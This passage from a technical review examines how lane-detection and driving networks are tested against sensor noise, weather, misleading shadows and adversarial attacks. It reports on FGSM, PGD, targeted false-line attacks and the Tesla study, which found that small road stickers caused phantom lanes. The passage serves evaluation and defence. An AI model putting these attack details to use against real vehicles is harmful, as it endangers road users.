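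They dropped five perturbation types that often produced invalid driving images, including rotation and both generative methods. They also excluded zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, over the 33.3-millisecond limit for running in a simulator, which left 32 types. To set the severity levels, they strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum at the last strength where the scene was still intelligible, and divided the range into five equal steps.

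Neither of the two tested systems outputs lane lines. SegFormer assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road or vehicle. The team tested it on simulated street scenes and scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area. They left shifts and changes of scale out of this test because the labels would have had to move too. The other system, DAVE-2, turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove in closed loop on ten roads at five severity levels, or 50 runs per perturbation, in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A run failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds.

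| Perturbation | SegFormer, mean IoU | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Shifted image | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer, with an IoU of 0.21 at the highest level, yet DAVE-2 had almost no failures under it. Changes in contrast showed the reverse pattern, harming DAVE-2 more than SegFormer. A ranking of perturbations from one network and task is therefore a poor guide to another. Results also differed between simulators, most sharply for snow. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each simulator models the car's motion, but they also trained a separate DAVE-2 for each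 simulator, so the networks may differ too.

A run can count as successful even if the car drives badly. With Gaussian noise, DAVE-2 completed 86 percent of its Udacity runs, but average jitter in the successful runs was 44.8 percent, up from 2.8 percent with clean images. Jitter measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes. Some perturbations affected speed more than steering. In Donkey Car, all 27 failures with increased colour saturation were timeouts. The poor result for shifted images is also hard to interpret, because a network that steers to compensate for an apparent turn may be doing what it learned to do.

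The team then retrained both systems on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14 to 57 percent in fog, from 42 to 78 percent in rain and from 35 to 78 percent in snow. The paper also reports a rise from 5 to 85 percent in dark, overcast scenes, but the 5 is probably a misprint for 50, because the paper lists seven failures before retraining and its other percentages fit 14 test roads.

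These gains are large, but they do not isolate the effect of the perturbations, because retraining also added new scenes and roads. The paper reports no control network retrained on the same additions without perturbations. Performance in clear weather also improved, from 64 to 78 percent for DAVE-2, which suggests that the extra data helped by itself. The weather was also not entirely new to the networks, because the retraining images included artificial fog, snow and changes in brightness. Smoothness worsened, with DAVE-2's jitter in clear weather rising from 2.3 to 5.2 percent.

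### PerturbationDrive

The same team published its software as an open-source library, and *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) describes an extended version. The library can alter a stored dataset, or it can run between a simulator and the driving system and perturb each camera frame before passing it on. It works with the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators and with CARLA, which is more detailed, and it records settings and random seeds so that others can repeat a failure.

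The extended version perturbs single frames and also offers effects that last over time. Raindrops, for instance, stick to a simulated lens and drift across it instead of flickering at random. This is more realistic for a lane tracker, which can smooth away an error in one frame but not one that persists.

The library can also confine a perturbation to the parts of the image that most influence the network. It calculates a map of these parts, turns it into a mask M with values between 0 and 1, and combines the original image I with its perturbed copy Î:

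I* = M ⊙ Î + (1 − M) ⊙ I,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Noise on the lane markings alone may be more revealing than the same noise spread over the sky.

Testing every combination of road, perturbation and severity would take too long, so PerturbationDrive can search for combinations that cause failures. The search requires the perturbation types to be ordered, and Leonhard and colleagues ranked them by how often each made DAVE-2 fail in 2,450 simulated scenarios. Engineers testing another network should probably make their own ranking, because the perturbations' effects varied so much in the benchmark.

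### Keeping perturbations out of training

Removing the exact test perturbation from the training set does not make a test independent. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on images overlaid with slightly shifted copies of themselves, without any motion blur. These networks did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, because the overlaid copies look like blur.

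To measure such resemblance, they represent a perturbation t by the average change φ(t) that it causes in the internal features of a classifier. The distance from a training scheme to a test corruption c is that of the closest augmentation a in a large sample:

distance = min over a of ‖φ(a) − φ̄(c)‖,

where φ̄(c) averages over random versions of the corruption. For 12 of 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the network's error. The team then built a set of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark but about as hard for an ordinary network. One method, which adds patches of Gaussian noise to training images, had reduced the error on the standard benchmark by almost 9 percentage points. On the new set it reduced it by about 1. AugMix, which combines many simple changes, kept more of its advantage, with a reduction of about 5 points instead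 of 9.

Lane detectors show a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT and UltraFast with common augmentations and with adversarial training, accuracy on roads with environmental illusions rose by an average of only 1.24 percent. Their own method, designed for those illusions, raised it by 4.23 percent.

A sound protocol has to separate perturbations by what they do to the image, not by their names in a software library:

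1. List the perturbations expected in the ODD and group those with similar effects, for example all losses of contrast.
2. Assign whole groups to training, to the choice of settings, or to the final test. Mintun and colleagues recommend a split of this kind between dissimilar perturbations.
3. Use different roads for each purpose as well, so that the network cannot benefit from having seen the scene.
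4. Train a control network on the same original images without the perturbations.
5. Report results for clean images, perturbations used in training and held-out perturbations separately, at each severity level.
6. If the final test leads to changes in the network, find new perturbations for the next one.

The record of the network's training data must include any pretraining data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that blur, compression damage and most other standard corruptions are no longer new to networks trained on huge collections of web images. If a lane detector is built on such a network, its pretraining data may already contain the "held-out" perturbations.

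A manufacturer would rather train the final network on every perturbation it knows about than hold some back for testing. One solution is to train several trial networks, leaving a different group of perturbations out of each one's training, and test each network on the group it missed. The final network can then learn from all the groups. The trial results estimate how well the training method copes with an unfamiliar group, but they do not directly test the final network. A new perturbation on the road may also differ more from the known groups than those groups differ from each other.

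Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, withhold half of their disturbances from training. RESBev is an add-on for networks that combine several camera images into an overhead view. It predicts the current view from the previous one and the car's motion, then uses this prediction to pick out reliable information from damaged images. Training used fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial input, FGSM and PGD. The test added snow, darkness, failed cameras, noise and a third kind of adversarial input, C&W.

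With LSS, one of the networks tested, RESBev raised the IoU for vehicles from 9.96 to 29.02 on the disturbances used in training and from 9.17 to 28.82 on the held-out ones. LSS without RESBev scored 33.03 on clean images. Almost all the benefit carried over, but most of the held-out disturbances resembled one used in training. Darkness and excess brightness both multiply the pixel values by a constant, snow and fog both reduce contrast, and failed cameras and lost frames both remove whole views. C&W, like PGD, optimises small changes to the pixels. Of the five held-out disturbances, strong random noise is the least like those used in training, so its rise in IoU from 8.64 to 28.27 with RESBev is the best evidence of transfer.

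RESBev's design probably explains much of this. On the training disturbances, the prediction from the previous view alone reached an IoU of 26.67, so most of the recovery did not depend on interpreting the damaged image. The same approach might help a lane tracker, because lane lines change little between frames, but Zhuo and colleagues tested vehicle detection, not lane detection. A harder split would hold back all adversarial inputs, or all losses of camera views, from training.

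## Sensor noise, weather and misleading road scenes

Most perturbations in the tests so far are software effects applied to finished images. How well the results apply to a real car depends on how closely those effects match what light, weather and electronics do to an image. Noise is a good place to start because its physics is well understood.

### How noise arises in a camera

The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras (EMVA, 2021) describes how a camera turns light into digital values. During the exposure, photons hit a pixel and a fraction of them release electrons. The electronics convert the collected charge into a voltage, amplify it and digitize it. If a pixel collects n electrons on average and the gain is K digital steps per electron, the average signal is S = Kn, plus a constant offset.

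Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same evenly lit road give slightly different counts. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the variance of this photon noise is n. The electronics add read noise, a random error with a standard deviation of σ electrons that is present even in complete darkness. Rounding to digital steps of size q adds a quantisation error anywhere between −q/2 and q/2, which has a variance of q²/12. Because the three sources are independent, their variances add up:

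variance = K²(n + σ²) + q²/12 = aS + b,

with a = K and b = K²σ² + q²/12. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) uses the same form. Engineers can measure a and b for each gain setting by photographing an evenly lit surface and complete darkness, then fitting a straight line to the variances.

Suppose a pixel collects 2,000 electrons by day and the read noise is 5 electrons. Ignoring quantisation, the total noise is √(2,000 + 25) = 45 electrons, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 44. At night the same pixel might collect 50 electrons. The total noise is then √(50 + 25), or about 8.7 electrons, so the ratio is about 6. Read noise causes about 1 percent of the variance by day and a third of it at night.

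A lane detector has to distinguish paint from asphalt, which is harder than measuring the brightness of one surface. If the asphalt returns half as much light as the paint, the difference by day is 1,000 electrons with a noise of 55, a signal-to-noise ratio of 18. At night the difference is 25 electrons with a noise of 11, a ratio of about 2. Averaging over 25 pixels of each surface would raise the night ratio to 11, so a network may still find a nearby marking in the dark, but a distant marking covers too few pixels to benefit much.

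Some noise does not average out in this way. Pixels differ slightly in sensitivity and in their output in darkness, which produces fixed-pattern noise that is the same in every frame. *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) notes that camera firmware often removes this noise because it is constant for each sensor. Row noise shifts all the pixels in a row together and appears as horizontal stripes. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) found that read noise can also produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution would.

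Low light can also distort colour. The camera subtracts a stored offset, the black level, from every pixel, but the true offset drifts with exposure time and sensor temperature. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* that low-light processing may amplify the image 100 times or more, so a tiny error in one colour channel becomes a visible colour cast in dark areas. Adding random black-level errors to the training images of a noise-removal network did not fully remove the cast. Estimating and correcting the error before removing the noise worked better. They evaluated photographs rather than lane detection, but a purple cast over a dark road could plausibly affect a network that uses colour to distinguish white from yellow lines.

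### Why Gaussian noise on a finished image is a poor substitute

Many robustness tests add Gaussian noise of constant strength to each pixel of the finished image independently. Real sensor noise is independent between pixels only until the camera's image signal processor (ISP) changes it. When the ISP fills in missing colours, it spreads each pixel's error over its neighbours, and *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) identifies this step as the main cause of correlated noise in finished images. Compression adds further correlation, according to *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025). Tone mapping and sharpening, which *Realistic Noise Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2023) also lists, change the noise by different amounts in dark and bright areas and along edges. EMVA does not allow its linear noise model to be used for cameras that denoise or sharpen their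 images.

Kousha, Maleky and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows*, tested how well simple models fit real camera noise. Using 320 pairs of noisy and clean images from five smartphones, they compared histograms of real and simulated noise by KL divergence, which is zero for identical histograms. Gaussian noise with constant variance scored 0.091. Letting the variance grow with brightness, which is right for raw images, lowered this only to 0.088. Their own neural network, which accounts for the camera, gain and clean image, scored 0.044. They rendered the images with a simplified software ISP, so noise from a car camera with stronger processing might differ even more from the simple models.

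The strength of the test noise is often wrong too. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) reports that the noise left in its processed real images had a standard deviation of less than half a brightness step. Zhuo and colleagues tested RESBev with noise of 10, 20 and 30 percent of the image's brightness range, or up to 77 of 255 steps. Becker and colleagues' measurements of the standard Gaussian noise test correspond to errors of about 19 steps at level 1 and 75 at level 5. If a camera brightens the night-time pixel from the example to 100 steps, the pixel's noise before denoising is about 17 steps. Level 1 is therefore comparable to unprocessed night noise but far too strong for daylight.

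An image signal processor (ISP) that strongly smooths a dark image may remove faint lane paint along with the grain, leaving what looks like clean asphalt. A network could pass the Gaussian noise test and still miss that line. A better test adds photon, read, row, fixed-pattern and quantisation noise to raw images, using values measured on the car's own camera, then runs the images through that camera's real ISP.

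### Blur, glare, rain and fog

Weather simulations need the same scrutiny. Fog scatters light from a marking out of the camera's line of sight and scatters daylight into it. If A is the brightness of the fog, a point of brightness I at distance Z appears as

I′ = I e^(−βZ) + A(1 − e^(−βZ)),

with β the attenuation per metre, as before. Zhuo and colleagues simulate fog with a model of this type. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a simpler formula that mixes the whole image with a patchy white pattern at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8, whatever the distance. At 0.8, every marking keeps 20 percent of its contrast. Real fog that leaves 20 percent at 40 metres would leave 67 percent at 10 metres, so the simple formula takes away nearby markings that a real car could still use.

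The same paper simulates motion blur by averaging 15 to 34 neighbouring pixels in each row. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, a sideways smear of 15 pixels requires the car to turn at 86 degrees per second, which no car does while following a lane. Blur from forward motion, which radiates from the vanishing point, is more relevant.

Glare adds light to both paint and asphalt. Suppose the paint has a brightness of 180 and the asphalt 90, on a scale with a maximum of 255. Adding 100 raises them to 255 and 190, so the line is still visible. Adding 165 instead raises both to 255, and no later processing can recover the line. The paper's simulated glare adds at least 255 at its centre, so the correct output there is no line.

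Raindrops on the windscreen distort the road behind them and may stay in place for many frames. Water on the road reflects lamps and the sky, which can make the asphalt as bright as the paint. Drawing streaks over a photograph of a dry road reproduces neither effect. The snow in Zhuo and colleagues' test consists of flakes in the air and reduced contrast, so it does not represent snow lying on the markings.

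A car could also try to detect such conditions and respond by slowing down or handing over control. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of driving images with 12 types of corruption at graded severities, includes a baseline model that estimates how degraded an image is. The correlation between its estimates and the true severity was 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but 0.12 for defocus, 0.09 for compression and −0.16 for sensor noise, so a monitor like this would give little warning of a noisy image.

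### From common corruptions to lanes in bad weather

ImageNet-C, the common-corruptions benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, set the pattern for most later tests. It applied 15 software effects, covering noise, blur, weather and digital damage, to photographs of everyday objects. Other researchers soon extended it to object detection. ImageNet-C's five severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. Becker and colleagues found that the lightest fog changed pixel values far more than the strongest JPEG compression, with peak signal-to-noise ratios of 13.9 and 24.4 decibels respectively. The benchmark contains no lane labels, so today it matters mainly as history and as a link to older results.

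Newer work tests lane detectors directly. In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used image-generation models to turn clear CULane images into scenes with snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. The method keeps the edges and labelled lane lines in place, so the original labels still apply. They trained CLRNet, an anchor-based network, on either 24,000 clear images or 4,000 clear and 20,000 generated ones, counting validation images. They tested it on generated images and on 200 real images of each condition. For the real images, the comparison network was trained on the same amount of original CULane data. The table gives F1 scores in percent, counting a line as correct if its strip overlaps the true one by at least half.

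| Condition | Generated test, clear training | Generated test, mixed training | Real test, CULane training | Real test, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 51.79 | 84.88 | 35.41 | 55.65 |
| Rain | 71.48 | 85.30 | 74.78 | 77.58 |
| Fog | 58.31 | 85.38 | 50.00 | 65.57 |
| Night | 62.67 | 91.59 | 22.47 | 60.02 |
| Dusk | 75.62 | 91.99 | 20.77 | 69.31 |

Training on more clear images barely improved performance. On a test set of 1,000 clear and 5,000 generated images, a network trained on only the 4,000 clear images had an overall F1 of 68.74, compared with 68.89 for one trained on 24,000 clear images. Adding generated weather images to the training set did help, but testing on images from the same generator exaggerates the benefit. After training on both clear and generated images, F1 in snow was 84.88 on generated images and 55.65 on real ones. The generator is also designed to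 keep lane markings recognisable, so it never produces images in which snow hides them.

The baseline for real images is less certain. Its five scores average 41, but Zhao and colleagues report an overall F1 of 53, which is possible only if the rainy images count for much more than the others. They also tried removing the weather effects from the real images before detection. The best snow-removal method raised the baseline F1 only from 35.41 to 37.21, and the best rain-removal method made almost no difference, so an image that looks better to a person is not necessarily easier for the network.

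A network's measured accuracy in bad weather also depends on how closely its predicted lines must overlap the labelled ones. A network designed for fog in *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025) achieved an F1 of 95.04 on foggy roads when the required overlap was 50 percent, but 45.02 when it was 85 percent. It found almost all the lines, but placed fewer than half of them precisely. For two parallel strips 30 pixels wide, 50 percent overlap allows a sideways error of 10 pixels, and 85 percent allows 2.4. With the example camera, these errors are 40 and 10 centimetres on the road 40 metres away.

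### Patterns that look like lane lines

Noise, fog and glare make the real markings harder to detect, usually over much of the image. An environmental illusion can instead make part of the image look like a line that does not exist. The rest of the image may be sharp, so an image-quality monitor would probably not flag the problem. Such an illusion is likely to make the network detect a false or displaced line rather than miss a real one.

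The shadow of a guard rail, for example, can resemble a lane marking. Suppose a rail 0.75 metres high stands one metre outside the edge line of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with the sun directly behind it. The shadow of the rail's top edge falls 0.75/tan(e) metres from the rail, where e is the sun's angle above the horizon, so it lies inside the lane when e is between about 9 and 37 degrees. The shadow's edge runs parallel to the real markings for as long as the rail continues, so smoothing over ten or even a hundred frames will not remove it. Light that passes under or through the rail can also form a bright stripe between two shadows, much like paint.

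Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, LanEvil++ (July 2026), around such scenes. They describe a road environment as static objects, moving objects and conditions such as light and weather. To create an illusion, they change one of these in the driving simulator CARLA and render the scene again, so the illusion is the only intended difference between the two versions. They chose the illusions based on contributory factors in US and UK crash databases, how often each illusion appears in driving datasets, and how often it coincides with failures in openpilot logs.

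The dataset has 14 illusions in four groups, with five severity levels and 94 simulated scenes. Of the 50,292 test images, 36,041 contain an illusion and the rest show the same kinds of scene without one. The training set has 40,000 images without designed illusions. The table gives each group's average losses across seven networks, in percentage points.

| Group | Illusions | Altered images | Accuracy loss | F1 loss |
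|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2.59 | 3.92 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 10,000 | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 6,441 | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 17,000 | 6.95 | 13.39 |

On average, accuracy fell by 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that shadows caused the largest loss of accuracy, but reflections reduced F1 slightly more than shadows did. Traffic obstruction differs from the other groups because pedestrians and vehicles mainly hide markings rather than imitate them.

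Losses rise sharply with severity, which these averages do not show. Accuracy fell by 2.51 points at level 1 and 19.07 at level 5, and F1 fell by 6.94 and 33.89 points. If all five levels counted equally and the loss never shrank as severity rose, the average accuracy loss would be at least 5.8 points. The published average is 5.27, so it must give more weight to mild illusions, and a manufacturer should look at the results for each level.

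### Results by type of network

The seven networks cover all five families described earlier. LaneFormer and CLRNet are newer anchor-based designs that use more information from the whole image.

| Network | Family | Accuracy, clean → illusion | F1, clean → illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | Anchor | 89.98 → 84.69 | 86.11 → 75.68 |
| CLRNet | Anchor | 88.21 → 83.49 | 83.40 → 73.89 |
| GANet | Keypoint | 88.08 → 80.55 | 83.25 → 68.64 |
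| LaneATT | Anchor | 78.85 → 73.53 | 53.80 → 42.95 |
| BezierLaneNet | Curve fitting | 75.52 → 70.00 | 47.95 → 39.49 |
| UltraFast | Row-wise | 69.90 → 65.45 | 31.65 → 23.57 |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 69.36 → 65.31 | 49.19 → 37.71 |

LaneFormer was the most accurate network both with and without illusions. SCNN lost the least accuracy but had the second-largest drop in F1, so its apparent robustness depends on the measure. A small loss of points can push many lines below the 85 percent threshold used to calculate F1.

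The results do not support a firm ranking of the families, because four of the five have only one representative and the networks already differed greatly on clean images. In the shadow scenes, the anchor-based LaneATT lost 6.59 points of accuracy, against 9.58 for GANet and 9.54 for BezierLaneNet. This does not support Sato and Chen's suspicion that anchor-based networks are prone to mistake straight features for lines. Zhang and colleagues also report that larger versions of the networks tended to be more accurate and more robust.

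In a small experiment with 100 images for each combination, pairs of illusions reduced GANet's accuracy by an average of 8.9 points, compared with about 7.5 for single illusions. The worst combination, a shadow with traffic obstruction, reduced it by 9.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about the driving scene in words. The models' answers scored 2.03 points lower on average when illusions were present. Shadows had the least effect and traffic obstruction the most, the opposite of what one might expect from the lane detectors' results. But the scores measure how closely an answer matches a reference text, and an answer can correctly mention a lane without locating it to within half a metre.

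### From images to driving

Small losses of accuracy can still lead to serious driving errors. Zhang and colleagues connected openpilot to CARLA and ran eight cases, two from each group, five times each with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They counted an illusion as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. The road-damage cases, which had caused the smallest loss of accuracy, met this criterion in 92.31 percent of frames. One car hit a wall after driving over tyre marks.

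The main text gives no rate for openpilot on the same roads without illusions, so it is unclear how much of the 92 percent the damage caused. For LMDrive, a driving system based on a vision-language model, the paper reports a rate of 11.25 percent without illusions and 77.5 percent with them. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the benchmark, also tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which stopped in six of eight cases. Stopping is less dangerous than steering into a wall, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a collision.

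LanEvil++ included a physical test on a table-top road with four rebuilt routes, where overhead lamps cast shadows and textured patches imitated road damage. A small JetBot vehicle using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without these illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second vehicle, a LIMO controlled by vision-language models, completed 23 runs without them and 4 with them. The differences are large, but both vehicles are much simpler than a car. The JetBot moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose only between left, right and straight ahead every half second. It had no tracker to smooth out brief errors.

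### Training against illusions

The training method in LanEvil++ selects images on which the network performs worse than average and computes an attention map for each, marking the regions that most influence the output. High-attention regions that do not overlap a true lane are likely sources of false lines, so the method cuts them out and blends them into low-attention areas of other training images. It does the opposite with regions the network wrongly neglected. The labels stay the same, so training penalizes the network for predicting lines from the added patterns.

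For LaneATT and UltraFast, this produced the 4.23-point gain reported earlier, compared with 3.76 for the 2024 version, which used only the high-attention regions. One strength of the method is that it does not need the test illusions in its training data. However, the overall gain does not show how much came from detecting fewer false lines and how much from better lane detection in general. The networks also did as well as or better than those trained by other methods under noise, blur, weather and compression, so the method does not seem to fix one weakness by introducing another.

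In the 2024 study, adversarial training, which uses images with tiny pixel changes optimised to cause errors, made the networks 1.45 points worse on illusions. Training against such changes therefore does not necessarily protect against shadows and repaired cracks.

### How far simulated scenes stand for real roads

Simulation lets a tester remove a shadow and leave everything else unchanged, which is not possible on a real road. However, a network may not react to a simulated shadow as it would to a real one.

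In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 100 people rated the naturalness of simulated images at 3.89 out of 5 and real ones at 3.98. The simulated images therefore look plausible to people, but networks may depend on textures that people ignore. LaneATT also had similar accuracy on simulated routes (71.1 percent) and their table-top copies (69.6 percent), but the copies were built to match the simulation, so this result does not show that the simulation matches a motorway.

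The simulated roads in LanEvil++ contain much of what a network needs to find real lane markings. A LaneATT network trained only on LanEvil++ reached an F1 of 91.56 on real TuSimple images, compared with 96.77 for one trained on TuSimple itself. Adding 100 real images to the LanEvil++ training data raised the F1 to 94.23.

In the reverse test, the network trained on TuSimple scored only 48.34 on the LanEvil++ test images, and further training on the simulated training set raised this to 62.92. That set contains no designed illusions, so the gain of almost 15 points must come from adapting to the simulator's roads, camera and rendering. The gains were 12 points for the network trained on CULane and 9 for the one trained on LLAMAS, another lane dataset. The gap between simulated and real images is large enough to matter when illusions lower F1 by about 10 points, although Zhang and colleagues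 call it small.

The best evidence comes from real photographs in the 2024 study. The team drove repeatedly along motorways and city streets, selected 1,400 frames covering all 14 illusions, and paired them with frames of normal scenes. LaneATT, trained on TuSimple, lost 13.55 points of accuracy with shadows, 12.84 with reflections, 8.61 with traffic obstruction and 7.48 with road damage. Losses were lower in simulation, where a smaller version of LaneATT lost between 2.43 and 7.59 points, but shadows and reflections were the most harmful groups in both settings.

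The comparison doesn't show that real illusions are always worse, because the team picked frames in which the illusions were visible, nobody matched their severity to the simulated levels, and the two networks had different training data. It supports using LanEvil++ to find which kinds of scene deserve attention, but not to predict how often a particular car will fail. The 50,292 images also come from only 94 scenes, which limits their statistical weight.

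The losses in accuracy may also understate the steering error, because the scoring allows large errors far from the camera. The simulated camera has a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, so its focal length is 640 pixels. The usual tolerance of 20 pixels then corresponds to 1.25 metres on the road 40 metres ahead. At that distance, a predicted line could follow a shadow more than a metre from the true marking and still count as correct.

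A manufacturer can narrow these gaps for the illusions that matter most. The guard-rail calculation, combined with a map and the sun's position, predicts when a shadow will fall inside the lane on a given road. A test car can record that road with the production camera at those times and again under an overcast sky. The paired recordings will match less exactly than simulated ones, but the paint, the asphalt and the ISP will be real. The same calculation also estimates how many hours a year the shadow falls inside the lane.

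## Adversarial inputs

Unlike noise, fog or a repaired crack, an adversarial input is an image, or an object placed in the scene, that someone has chosen by optimisation or search because it makes the network err. The attacker seeks the worst-case error defined earlier, which means finding the change δ to the image x that raises the lane error d the most:

maximise d(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in B.

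B is the set of changes the attacker can make, and a result means little unless the tester states B. A common choice allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most e. A patch attack allows any change inside a small region and none outside it. For a physical attack, B contains only patterns that someone could print, paint or cast on the road. B should also exclude changes that alter the correct answer, such as repainting the lane lines, because that moves the lane and a network that follows the new lines is right.

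A tester can also look for the smallest e that causes a failure. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (2019) applies this measure to networks that locate the lane centre in TuSimple images. Ordinary and robustly trained networks performed about equally well on average, but some of the robustly trained ones needed a larger e to fail on a large share of the images.

### Gradient attacks

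A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image. This gradient shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each colour value increases slightly. Attackers usually use a loss instead of the lane error itself because post-processing steps, such as discarding weak candidate lines, have no useful derivative.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It moves every colour value by the full amount e in the direction that raises the loss:

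x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓL).

No other change within the bound does better if the loss rises in a straight line over that distance. If the loss curves, FGSM can miss much of the possible damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ))).

The projection Π pulls any value that has moved more than e from the original back to the limit.

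In *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*, Bond and Lingg (2022) applied PGD to a segmentation network they had trained on TuSimple images at General Motors. They used 20 steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the bound corresponds to a change of only 4 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The F-measure (the F1 score over pixels) fell from 0.59 to 0.00. The network typically labelled the whole image as one lane line.

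The error with the largest loss is not necessarily the most dangerous, because a simple plausibility check could reject the output. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss for a wrong answer that the attacker picks. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) used PGD in this way in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* to make LaneNet, another segmentation network, draw false lines of their choice. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the output matched the chosen lines with an IoU of 0.72, a closer match than LaneNet achieved with real lines in unaltered images.

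### Why noise cannot replace a search

A linear score shows how far random noise can fall short of the worst case. Let the score be Σwᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are the colour values and the wᵢ are fixed weights, and think of it as the sideways position of a line. If each value may change by at most e, the worst change moves every value in the direction of its weight's sign and shifts the score by

e Σ|wᵢ|.

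If each value instead changes by +e or −e at random, most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, the variances add up, and the typical shift is

e √(Σwᵢ²).

For n Gaussian weights with standard deviation s, the average of |wᵢ| is s√(2/π). The worst shift is then about e·n·s√(2/π) and the typical one about e·s√n, so their ratio is √(2n/π). A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 2,764,800 values, so the ratio is about 1,300. If noise of this strength typically moves the line by a millimetre, the worst change of the same strength moves it by about 1.3 metres.

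Running more noise tests will not produce a shift close to the worst case. Even 1 percent of the worst-case shift is 13 standard deviations from the average for random signs, and the probability of reaching it is below 1 in 10³⁹.

Real networks depart from this calculation. Their response curves and levels off, and Bond and Lingg found that the loss stopped rising after a few PGD steps. Pixels also differ in influence, and if only 1 percent of the values matter, the ratio drops to about 130. For LaneNet's smaller input of 512 by 288 pixels, the ratio is about 530. Real disturbances are also correlated between pixels. A uniform change in brightness pushes all values the same way and shifts the linear score by e|Σwᵢ|, which can be anything from zero to the worst case. The gap remains large as long as many pixels influence the output, but the figure of 1,300 is not a prediction for any particular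 detector.

Bond and Lingg also measured robustness with noise, which allows a direct comparison. They made 160 noisy copies of each image and counted how many kept at least 90 percent of the original image's score. If p, a cautious estimate of that share, is above one half, the method yields a radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For every image within Euclidean distance R of the original, at least half of all noisy copies should then pass too. With their σ of 0.1, even 160 passes out of 160 give a p of only 0.981 and an R of about 0.21. That distance is used up by changing one colour value of one pixel by 27 brightness steps. Changing every value by the 4 steps allowed to PGD covers a distance of 52, about 250 times as far.

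The noise score distinguished adversarially trained networks from an ordinary one, but it ranked the two adversarially trained networks in the opposite order from PGD at bounds above 8/255. A manufacturer that relied on noise alone could therefore have picked the network that is weaker under attack.

Experiments with patches support the same conclusion. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on four end-to-end driving planners. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch succeeded against all four, while a patch of random texture did not change the collision rates. One drive is a small sample, and across the full set of drives the optimised patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3 percent.

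### Black-box search and the Tesla study

A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Searching over 2.8 million colour values is impractical without a gradient, so attackers usually describe a pattern by a few numbers, such as its length and brightness, and search over those.

Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported the best-known early example in 2019. Jing, Tang and colleagues give the full account in *Too Good to Be Safe*. They studied a Tesla Model S running 2018 Autopilot software. They found the camera image and the lane output in the computer's memory, which let them insert altered images and record the response without knowing how the network worked.

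The search looked for road marks that a person would barely notice but the network would detect as a line. It scored each pattern of marks by dividing the total confidence of the pixels in the false line by the total brightness added to the image. Of five search methods, particle swarm optimisation worked best. It repeatedly adjusts a group of candidate patterns, moving each one towards its own best result so far and the best result in the group.

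Across five scenes, the best marks averaged 2 centimetres wide and 93 centimetres long, and were brighter than the ground by 17 steps on a 255-step scale. In one scene, a mark 1 centimetre wide made the network detect a clear lane line where it had found none. Long, narrow marks worked better than short, wide ones. White stickers on real ground had the same effect in bright and dark surroundings.

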